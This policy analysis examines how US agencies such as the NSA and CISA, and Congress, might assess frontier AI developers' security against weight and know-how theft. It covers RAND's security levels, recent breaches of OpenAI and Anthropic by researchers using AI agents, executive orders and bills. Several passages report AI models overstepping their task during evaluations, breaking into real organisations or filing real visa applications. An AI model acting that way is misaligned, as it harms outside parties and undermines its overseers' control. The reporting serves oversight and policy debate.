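# Proposals for national intelligence and cybersecurity agencies to assess the security of frontier AI developers

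## What would it mean for a government agency to assess an AI lab's security?

A frontier developer, often called a lab, is a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable so far. These companies have files and know-how that foreign intelligence services have reason to want, and some officials, legislators and researchers would like a government agency to check how well the companies protect them. Candidates in the United States include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles civilian cyber defence. Britain has the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute, and the European Union has the AI Office.

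A security assessment examines how well a developer protects its weights, code, staff and sites against attackers. How demanding it needs to be depends on what the developer could lose and who might attack.

### What an attacker could take or damage

The weights of a model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a study from a non-profit American research organisation, concentrates on weights because they are the product of nearly everything that is expensive about making a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (chunks of text a little shorter than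 a word). These prices are old, but running a stolen model is still far cheaper than building one.

A developer cannot take back stolen weights. It can change a stolen password or close the account of someone abusing its online service, but neither step affects a copy on someone else's machines, where the developer's rules and monitoring no longer apply. RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern models from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024. This irreversibility is the main reason to examine a developer's defences before an incident, since an inquiry afterwards can establish little more than how the weights got out.

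The algorithmic techniques that make models better or cheaper are harder to protect than model weights. Weights run to terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few machines and watch for large transfers, but an eavesdropper may learn a valuable technique from one phone call. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen model is useful at once, while a stolen technique is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though they can then apply it to every later model too. Some techniques stay secret only briefly because rivals discover them independently.

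An intruder might also want to sabotage a developer's work by corrupting training data, planting a flaw in the code or halting a training run. RAND accepts that such sabotage matters but leaves it out of its study. Its security levels cover only theft, so a developer could do well on them and still be open to sabotage.

### Five levels of protection, five classes of attacker

The best-known yardstick for theft of weights is RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies and six of them government security specialists. They drew up a list of 38 ways to steal weights, which runs from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. They then sorted attackers into five classes and had experts score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for a single operation of each class. A developer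 reaches a given level when it can withstand the attacker class of the same number:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them.
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state services.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Each class can do everything the weaker ones can. RAND describes the strongest class as roughly a thousand specialists who work for years on one target, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Even the most advanced states rarely mount such an operation, but public evidence of state capacity makes its scale more plausible. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a 2013 Washington Post report. The Pentagon budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and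 Christopher Wray, while director of the FBI, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. These totals cover whole states, so they indicate how much a government could direct at one lab but aren't evidence that any government has done so.

The scale is least certain at its highest levels. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about states. They disagreed most about whether states can read secrets from the signals that equipment gives off, and about how many undisclosed software flaws states can exploit. In 2024, RAND judged it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the missing measures might take around five years to develop. If that still holds, no agency could honestly certify a commercial AI service at SL5.

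Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel five-level scale for know-how, with 44 routes of theft. They note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. A single grade for the whole lab would hide that difference.

### Where developers stand

Outsiders can only estimate how secure frontier developers are. In 2024 RAND listed measures that these developers had not yet fully put in place, most of them feasible within about a year: keeping copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, setting up programmes against insider threats, and hiring outsiders to simulate realistic attackers. Two years later Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels of the know-how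 scale. Their evidence comes from a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews with 20 experts, not from an inspection of any company. A generous reading of it puts most developers at around level 2, which protects against an opportunist but not a criminal syndicate, let alone an intelligence service.

Break-ins by security researchers in 2026 provide more concrete but patchy evidence. In July, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a small security firm, got from OpenAI's public developer forum into its internal code repository. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports the firm's claim that they used Anthropic's Claude and took less than 72 hours. They spent under $3,000 on AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). OpenAI thanked them, paid a $6,500 reward and revoked the sign-in tokens involved.

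The Anthropic case followed in early October, when Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, told Anthropic that it had reached the company's internal data and its messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The primary account is Cathedral's own report, which The Washington Post obtained and covered on 26 October. According to Inc. Russia's retelling of the Post's story, Cathedral's researchers first spent several days attacking Anthropic's software directly, without success. They then turned to the commercial programs that Anthropic, like many other companies, uses for sales and administration. AI agents took less than 12 hours to find routes through flaws in those programs to meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

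Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, according to a statement in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, and Anthropic shut off the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of breaking the rules of its reward programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Both companies have a stake in their version of events. Cathedral sells AI-driven security to the US government, and Infobae remarks that a frightening report is its best advertising. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request and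 thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

Neither team reached the weights, and the two cases don't show whether the defences around them would hold. Infobae concludes that every lab is now two companies, one that guards its models closely and one that runs payroll and chat on the same tools as any ordinary business. That seems about right for weights but less so for know-how, much of which sits in the second company's code repositories, meeting transcripts and chat. OpenAI and Anthropic both build mainly on Slack, according to the newsletter thezvi. So Anthropic's assurance about code and weights, even if entirely correct, covers only part of what a foreign intelligence service would want.

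The cases also cast some doubt on the attacker classes, which rate an operation largely by its people, time and money. Three people with a few thousand dollars' worth of AI got into OpenAI's code. RAND warned that its scores described feasibility at the time and could change substantially. At Anthropic, the agents succeeded where humans had failed, but the agents also had an easier target, so the two results are not directly comparable.

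Insiders are a separate worry, one on which RAND's experts mostly agreed. According to Infobae, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October, accusing him of hiding a recorder in the USB port of a television in the executives' meeting room. The accusation is unproven, but software testing would not have found such a device.

### Four things called "assessment"

Officials and researchers use "assessment" to mean at least four activities, and a reader who confuses them can think a proposal is much stronger than it is.

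Written guidance is the lightest form of involvement. An agency publishes advice, such as how to restrict access to model weights, and companies choose whether to follow it. The agency learns nothing about any particular developer. When a company asks for advice, it describes its systems to agency staff, who comment on them and may warn it about current threats. The agency learns only what the company chooses to show.

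In red-team testing, people with permission to attack a system try to get in. This produces evidence that no questionnaire can, and RAND wanted developers to engage outside testers who would reasonably simulate the attackers that matter. That is difficult at the upper levels. A team that gets in within 12 hours has proved that a weakness exists, but a month of finding nothing shows little about what a thousand people could do in three years. Cathedral worked under an established reward programme, and it and Anthropic still disagree about what disclosure it owed the company. An agency with access to far more sensitive systems would have to settle disclosure terms before it started testing.

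Certification with consequences means that an authorised body formally finds that a developer meets a stated security standard, and that a contract, a licence, permission to release a model or something similar depends on the finding. A company can receive guidance, advice or poor test results and change nothing, but certification adds a penalty for inaction. A separate RAND study compares existing compliance regimes that could supply that penalty. Certification also requires a standard precise enough for a company to fail. RAND's five levels come with lists of benchmark measures, but RAND offered them as a shared language between companies and policymakers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their own framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. Someone would have to turn either framework into a set of requirements before a body could certify companies against it.

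### Testing a model is not testing the company

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software. It is easy to confuse with a security assessment because both involve the same agencies, companies and vocabulary. In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the company's Mythos model, and that it had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems (KIRO 7, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The agencies learned about the model and the government's own computers, but not about whether a foreign service could steal Mythos from Anthropic. US policy has the same gap. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has the NSA Director determine whether a model's hacking ability passes a classified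 threshold, but that determination does not cover the developer's security.

Capability evaluation and security assessment sometimes overlap. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models, sent to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network, broke into real organisations instead. A misconfiguration had left test machines with live internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the exercises, knew about it until extra monitoring picked it up. A capability evaluator would conclude that the models can break into weakly defended companies, while a security assessor would have cared about the open connection and how long it went unnoticed.

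### Why a state agency at all

Commercial firms can test a company's defences against criminals, but they don't know all the methods that states use. RAND found that even some senior security experts are unaware of certain offensive tools or presume them infeasible, especially those of well-resourced states. For a few advanced attacks, it had to rely on experts' testimony because there was no public evidence. An intelligence agency knows such methods from running similar operations and watching foreign ones, and its classified reporting may show which developer a foreign service is currently targeting. It may also be able to help a company protect itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at the top two levels, which include vetting staff to government standards and shielding rooms against leaking signals, might be out of reach without government help. However, RAND names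 several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and people who are good at breaking into systems are not necessarily good at assessing their security.

### Four questions for every proposal

Because proposals differ so much in what they mean by assessment, it helps to ask the same things of each.

1. Who would assess? An intelligence agency knows the attackers best. A civilian body may find it easier to persuade a company, and its foreign customers, that the visit is not itself a form of spying.

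2. Under what legal authority? Power to publish advice is not power to enter a private network, and an agency that lacks the second needs either the company's consent or a new law.

3. With what capacity? Simulating a state attacker takes scarce people with security clearances, and agencies short of staff would have to take them off other work.

4. Could the company refuse? Under a voluntary scheme the developer with the weakest defences has the most reason to decline, or to agree only to a narrow test. A compulsory scheme removes that choice, but then somebody has to write the standard, decide what happens to a company that falls short of it, and be willing to carry that out against a firm whose models the government may itself be using.

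## What has the White House asked the agencies to do?

Between October 2023 and October 2026, the White House issued or brokered eight measures that relate to the security of frontier AI. None of the published texts lets an official enter a developer's network or offices without the company's agreement. Some of the measures have "security" in their titles but are about what models can do.

| Date | Measure | Models or developers' security? | Could a company refuse? |
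|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Both | No, but it only had to report; revoked January 2025 |
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 | Both | Yes; rescinded June 2026 |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Both | Yes |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409, section 3 | Models | It could refuse access, but not the "covered" label |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11, section 4(c) | Developers' security | Yes |
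| August 2026 | Framework under Order 14409 | Models | Yes |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Companies' internal controls | Yes |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Incidents and oversight | Not settled |

### Two directives that no longer apply

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the only one of the eight that required companies to report on their own security. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supply. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government how they protected the training process and the weights, both physically and digitally. The government had to rely on the companies' own accounts, so this was disclosure rather than assessment. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes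 a shift in federal policy since then from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards protecting AI from outside attack. The revocation seems slightly at odds with that shift, because it removed the only duty to report such protections.

National Security Memorandum 25 followed on 24 October 2024, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. It directed agencies to give developers timely warnings about hackers and foreign spies, and it had the NSA's AI Security Center prepare fast classified tests of models' hacking ability, but it placed no duties on companies. Trump rescinded it in June 2026, but both the warnings and the testing came back that same month in separate documents.

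### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is a list of recommended actions and gave no agency a new power. Four of its recommendations matter here:

- The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI (the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models) and the intelligence agencies should work with leading American developers to help them protect their innovations against hackers, insiders and other threats.
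- The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, should write technical standards for high-security AI data centres, together with industry.
- The Department of Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, the president's adviser on cyber policy, should set up a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure.
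- CAISI should lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers.

Only the recommendation on protecting innovations is directly about the labs. It names many agencies but doesn't specify what they would do at the labs, so an agency could satisfy it with a briefing. CAISI's testing evaluates model capabilities, and the information-sharing centre is mainly for operators of infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

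The data-centre standards are for sites that run military and intelligence work. The plan wants these sites to withstand the most capable state attackers, roughly the same attackers that RAND's SL5 is meant to stop. A published standard at that level would also give an assessor something concrete to measure a lab's own data centres against, but the plan doesn't propose applying it to them.

### Executive Order 14409: a test of models

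Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Its opening section makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its operative sections don't direct any agency to provide that protection at an AI company. Section 2 covers defending government systems and finding software flaws, and section 4 covers prosecuting people who use AI to hack. Section 3 deals with frontier developers, but it covers their models.

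Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design a process that works as follows:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, meaning a set of secret tests of how well a model can hack, and fix the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA.
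2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to selected organisations, which may itself come well before the public release.

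The order makes the government's access to the models subject to "appropriate" requirements on cybersecurity, insider risk, confidentiality and protection of intellectual property. These conditions are most naturally read as protecting the developer from carelessness or leaks by the government. The order contains no comparable requirement for the developer to show that its own staff and systems are safe.

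Government access could make the theft problem somewhat worse. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), "access" might mean using a model through a service the company controls, or running a version inside a government environment. The second arrangement may create another copy of the weights that needs defending, although one of RAND's basic recommendations was to limit the number of copies. The Congressional Research Service raises a related concern, that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems creates a target for attackers.

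### How voluntary is it?

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Defense One describes this as an explicit prohibition, which is slightly stronger than the text. The clause limits how agencies can interpret section 3. It doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law, and it doesn't mention security standards for companies. Section 3 doesn't authorise agencies to make developers protect their weights either, but the licensing clause would be the main obstacle to such a requirement only if an agency made it a condition of releasing a model.

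Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, which determines the label, and that the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark that earns it the label, and can decline only the later step of handing over access. He reads the order's text correctly, although a company that joins the framework can ask where its model stands. The order attaches no penalty to the label, so his objection bears on the consequences a later rule might attach to it.

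SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* cites a commentator who says the review is voluntary because no statute supports a compulsory one. The commentator leaves open whether Congress will eventually tie the review to government purchasing or export approvals. Until it does, a company's decision to take part does not affect its right to sell anything.

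In practice, a developer may still feel that refusing to cooperate with the NSA is risky. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export control dispute, and that the administration later lifted the restrictions. A developer deciding whether to cooperate presumably remembers that other parts of the government can interrupt its business. That gives the administration leverage but not a legal power to assess security, and a court might closely scrutinize an attempt to use export controls for that purpose.

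The Congressional Research Service also says the scheme could miss something even if everyone behaves well, because major developers might decline to join, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. Developers that do join may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own red-team tests. Some of those questions could be about security, but the order doesn't require them to be.

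### NSPM-11: an offer to help labs protect themselves

Three days after the executive order, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Most of it directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but Section 4(c) comes closer than any other provision in current policy to having an intelligence agency assess a lab.

The White House gave four officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that would help secure America's most advanced AI technologies. The officials are the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director, who is to act through the AI Security Center. The only threat the section names is the "malicious distillation attack", in which someone asks a model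 many questions and trains a cheaper one on the answers. An attacker can do this through an ordinary customer account, without breaking into anything.

Under the section, the officials "shall" develop partnerships with "willing" companies, so the officials cannot simply ignore the instruction, but any company can decline. The partnerships "may" include six listed activities, so an agency could carry out one of them, or none, and still comply.

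Threat intelligence is the easiest of the six for a spy agency to provide, since the agency can share it without looking at the company's systems. It is also the hardest for the company to get elsewhere. However, the agency will not find out whether the company acted on the warning.

Joint AI red-team exercises are the activity most like a security assessment, but "red-teaming" has two common meanings. AI companies use it for attempts to make a model misbehave, while security staff use it for simulated break-ins. The second meaning fits better because the sentence is about securing technology, but the wording would equally cover an exercise in which NSA staff tried to distil a model through its public service. "Joint" also suggests that the company helps choose the targets. A lab could offer its well-guarded weight storage and leave out the sales and office software through which Cathedral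 got into Anthropic.

Help with personnel vetting addresses the insider threat. Government investigators can check job applicants against records that no company can search. The memorandum offers this help but does not require vetted staff for sensitive posts. Employers would also need a lawful way to act on what they learned, which section 4(c) does not address.

Joint security research covers work that the private sector "cannot undertake alone". This research could be important at the top of RAND's scale, because the defences needed there did not exist in 2024. Work on the physical and cyber security of data centres may involve inspecting sites closely, though the section mentions only enhancing security, not grading it.

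The last item is technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners", meaning the companies that supply the US military. The NSA already gives these companies free cybersecurity services, so this extends existing work to AI labs. Defence contractors must also meet security rules written into their contracts, but section 4(c) extends only the support, so a lab could accept the help and do little with it without breaching the memorandum.

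The 2025 Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI to help developers protect their innovations. Section 4(c) gives neither a role, and Trump did not address the memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce. Responsibility for the labs' own security has moved towards the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which may make some companies more hesitant to volunteer.

Other parts of NSPM-11 could reach developers indirectly, as government suppliers. Section 5(e) calls for a strategy with baseline AI security practices, and section 5(f) calls for standard test methods that include checking whether high-security AI systems conform to requirements. Both are for the "national security enterprise", the agencies that do national security work. Under section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's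 policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able, without the government's approval, to switch off or alter an AI system that the military relies on. Under the published policies, this penalty applies more clearly to suppliers that might withhold or change their models than to suppliers whose models might be stolen.

Trump also ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days. It might contain more about the labs, though an annex addressed to agencies could not by itself bind a private company.

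### What the agencies had delivered by October

Public reporting from around the 3 October deadline does not identify any partnership formed under section 4(c). This is only weak evidence that none was formed, because a lab might not want to publicize that an intelligence agency is vetting its engineers, and the agency would probably prefer to keep it quiet too.

There are signs of contact between the NSA and frontier developers, but they mostly concern models. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an event in late August that there were "a lot of conversations happening" with industry, especially frontier developers. According to Defense One, he also said that the agency wanted access to all the models. He didn't say which companies were involved, or whether any had shown the agency an unreleased system. Defense One also cites New York Times reporting that the NSA has been experimenting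 with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in foreign ones. This gives the NSA reasons to be interested in Anthropic's products, but it is little evidence of whether the agency has examined Anthropic's security.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that in October NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, including during model training. This written guidance came out the day after the first meeting of Trump's new AI task force, and it is not evidence of a section 4(c) partnership.

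### The unpublished August framework

The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 was due on 1 August. Four days later, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House was working out secret safety measures with companies and that lawmakers were attacking its strategy as "ad-hoc". The White House has not published the framework. At the end of August, Defense One could not confirm that the programme was fully running or that any company had submitted a model.

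One part of the design became public. The White House told major developers in August that the testing would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports this alongside the administration's wish to see American open-source AI adopted around the world. The exclusion is hard to defend for a test of hacking ability, because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. It matters less for protecting weights, since anyone can already download those of an open model. But a company that publishes one model may keep its next model and its best techniques private, and those would still need protection.

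The most developed criticism comes from Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, while nobody outside is technically able to catch a mistake. The order's wording makes this worse, because "such a determination" directly follows a phrase about determining the threshold, so the Director appears to set the threshold as well as judge individual models. Consultation with other officials provides some check, but they all work for the same president and none can overrule the Director.

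Liu also criticises the lack of public criteria for "trusted partners". A company that gets early access to a powerful hacking model has an advantage over one that doesn't, and a rejected applicant has no standard to appeal to.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. Good tests of hacking ability may rely on unpatched software flaws, and publishing the tests would help attackers. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. A public list of covered models would also show foreign intelligence services which weights the NSA considers most dangerous, although developers' announcements already give them a fair idea.

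Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors, so that the NSA would not have to check its own work. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would test. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu accepts that another layer takes time and money but thinks this is manageable. The proposal's weakness is that the centres depend on contracts with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be better placed to find technical errors than to resist pressure from those agencies.

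Her proposal is about testing models, but it would be at least as useful for assessing developers. If the NSA wrote a secret security standard and inspected labs against it, a company that failed would have the same trouble finding out whether the inspectors were wrong. A security standard is also easier to publish than a hacking test. RAND published its lists of protective measures, and a lab has to know what to build.

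Civilian assessments may be becoming secret too. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office mentions reports that CAISI, which tests models under voluntary agreements, had been told to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are correct, outsiders have lost a source they might have compared with the NSA's conclusions.

### The September accord and its outside auditors

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) notes that it is voluntary. A company that ignored it would therefore not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment and the president's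 displeasure.

Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and helps lead the new task force, discussed outside audits of AI companies in a CNBC interview on 12 October. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he suggested independent auditors could carry out security audits and report to corporate boards, while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he said of companies' assurances about their own work. An outside audit would at least involve someone other than the company, but how much it adds to security depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may look at and who reads the result.

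Kupor's version resembles financial auditing, in which a private firm does the checking with the state's backing. It would save the agencies a lot of work. A commercial auditor could probably tell whether a lab meets the lower RAND levels. It would need classified help to assess the upper levels, and neither the accord as reported nor Kupor's remarks explain how it would get that help.

### The Super Intelligence Force

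Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group is to review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and recommend better ways to respond, including under existing government powers. Within 120 days it must also report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI.

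The deadline depends on when the 120-day window starts. Counting from the announcement gives 1 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the first official meeting on 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, which gives 12 February.

At that meeting the leaders commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the study's three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Theft from developers could come under the first or the third, but it is not listed separately. Stan cites a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, that attendees did not discuss new laws or rules.

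After the meeting, Clayton called commercial and state-sponsored spying on labs "realities" and pointed to the case of the OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He didn't claim that a state was behind the alleged bugging. The committees that the Force set up deal with incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, and none has the specific job of examining labs' defences.

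Geller (2026) writes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is also "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Its absence is surprising because the task force is so concerned with incident reports and critical infrastructure, which CISA routinely handles.

Most of the Force's early work has been about models that misbehave. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website between May and August. The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate delay. Michael is designing the reporting system. MeriTalk reports that Clayton has said the Force is considering mandatory reporting. He has not identified a law that would compel it.

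Incident reports help assessors judge security because they show how defences fail in practice, but they arrive after the failure and cover only what somebody noticed. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that AI companies often disclosed this year's breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after outside researchers had found them. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model's weights, the theft might never be reported.

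The Force met again on 12 November. According to Constantin, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, and members discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could disclose attacks against them without legal trouble. The Justice Department had announced its own AI task force a week earlier, with the FBI among its members. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the department's task force as mainly coordinating investigations and prosecutions, including those over misuse of AI by foreign states. The department's task force will also write guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures, which might give labs some reason to keep good security records.

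In November, Trump also removed Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who was to run the accord's working group with Clayton. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that Clayton is filling in while Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, awaits Senate confirmation. For now, Clayton heads the intelligence community, chairs the Force and holds the office that the NSA Director must consult before labelling a model "covered". This makes Liu's objection about outside validation rather stronger than when she wrote it.

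On 25 November the White House said it would reorganise its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, a wire report, adds that the administration had exempted CISA from hiring limits and that the agency expected to hire more than 400 people in the coming months. The White House statement also mentioned work with technology companies to test advanced models and find security weaknesses. It announced no programme for assessing the companies themselves, so if the Force's February report includes one, it will most likely come from Kupor's idea of audits that officials can verify.

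## What has Congress required or proposed?

Congress has told the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign theft, but it has not given the agency the power to inspect AI developers. The instruction is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law on military policy. The 2026 version also contains that year's intelligence authorization act, which covers the spy agencies, and procurement rules that could affect AI companies selling to the Pentagon.

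Lawmakers had already introduced two longer bills on the same subject. In June 2025, two House members from each party introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). Senator Todd Young, a Republican, followed in November with S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). Neither had become law by early 2026. Section 6601 isn't formally an edited version of either bill, so negotiators didn't necessarily strike out the clauses that appear in the bills but not in the section.

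| | H.R. 3919 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the NSA produce? | An "AI Security Playbook" with an unclassified part | Unclassified guidance, plus classified material for briefing service providers | Guidance, at whatever classification the NSA Director chooses |
| Which AI? | Systems whose theft the Director thinks would gravely threaten national security | The same, plus the AI supply chain | "Advanced" AI, with no definition |
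| Which attackers? | States and other well-resourced groups | The same | Hostile states |
| Theft or sabotage? | Theft | Both | Both |
| Must the NSA visit facilities? | Yes | Yes | No mention |
| Must it review company documents? | Yes | Yes, but only public ones | No mention |
| Must it name security levels that need government involvement? | Yes, if there are any | No | No |
| Deadline for the final report | 270 days | 365 days | None |
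| Does a company have any duty? | No | No | No |

### What the law left out

The biggest difference is the clause on security levels. Under H.R. 3919, the NSA would have had to identify any security levels that require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing advanced AI, and describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment, with security clearances for staff and measures against spies. In effect, the NSA would have had to decide when a private company can no longer protect a model by itself. RAND's work on SL5 suggests that there may well be such a point. The House sponsors added that the clause did not authorise any regulation or enforcement. It would have produced a study, which Congress could have used as a basis for later laws.

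The two bills define the AI they cover in almost the same way, including private and government systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as hacking, biological weapons, persuasion or self-improvement. Both bills also define theft broadly enough to include the loss of "core algorithmic insights" and the exploitation of public interfaces, which would probably cover distillation. Section 6601 contains neither definition. That leaves the NSA free to adapt as the technology changes, but a company can't tell from the law whether the guidance is meant for it.

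Both bills would have sent NSA staff to places where companies develop AI, but it is unclear whether the visits were meant to assess security. The stated purpose of the visits, interviews and document reviews was to "assess and anticipate the capabilities" of advanced systems. The documents for review did concern security, and an expert visiting a data centre would presumably notice obvious security flaws. Still, the sponsors seem to have confused assessing AI capabilities with assessing developers' security. Young's limit to public documents would have weakened the review further, because a published policy doesn't show whether a developer's staff follow it.

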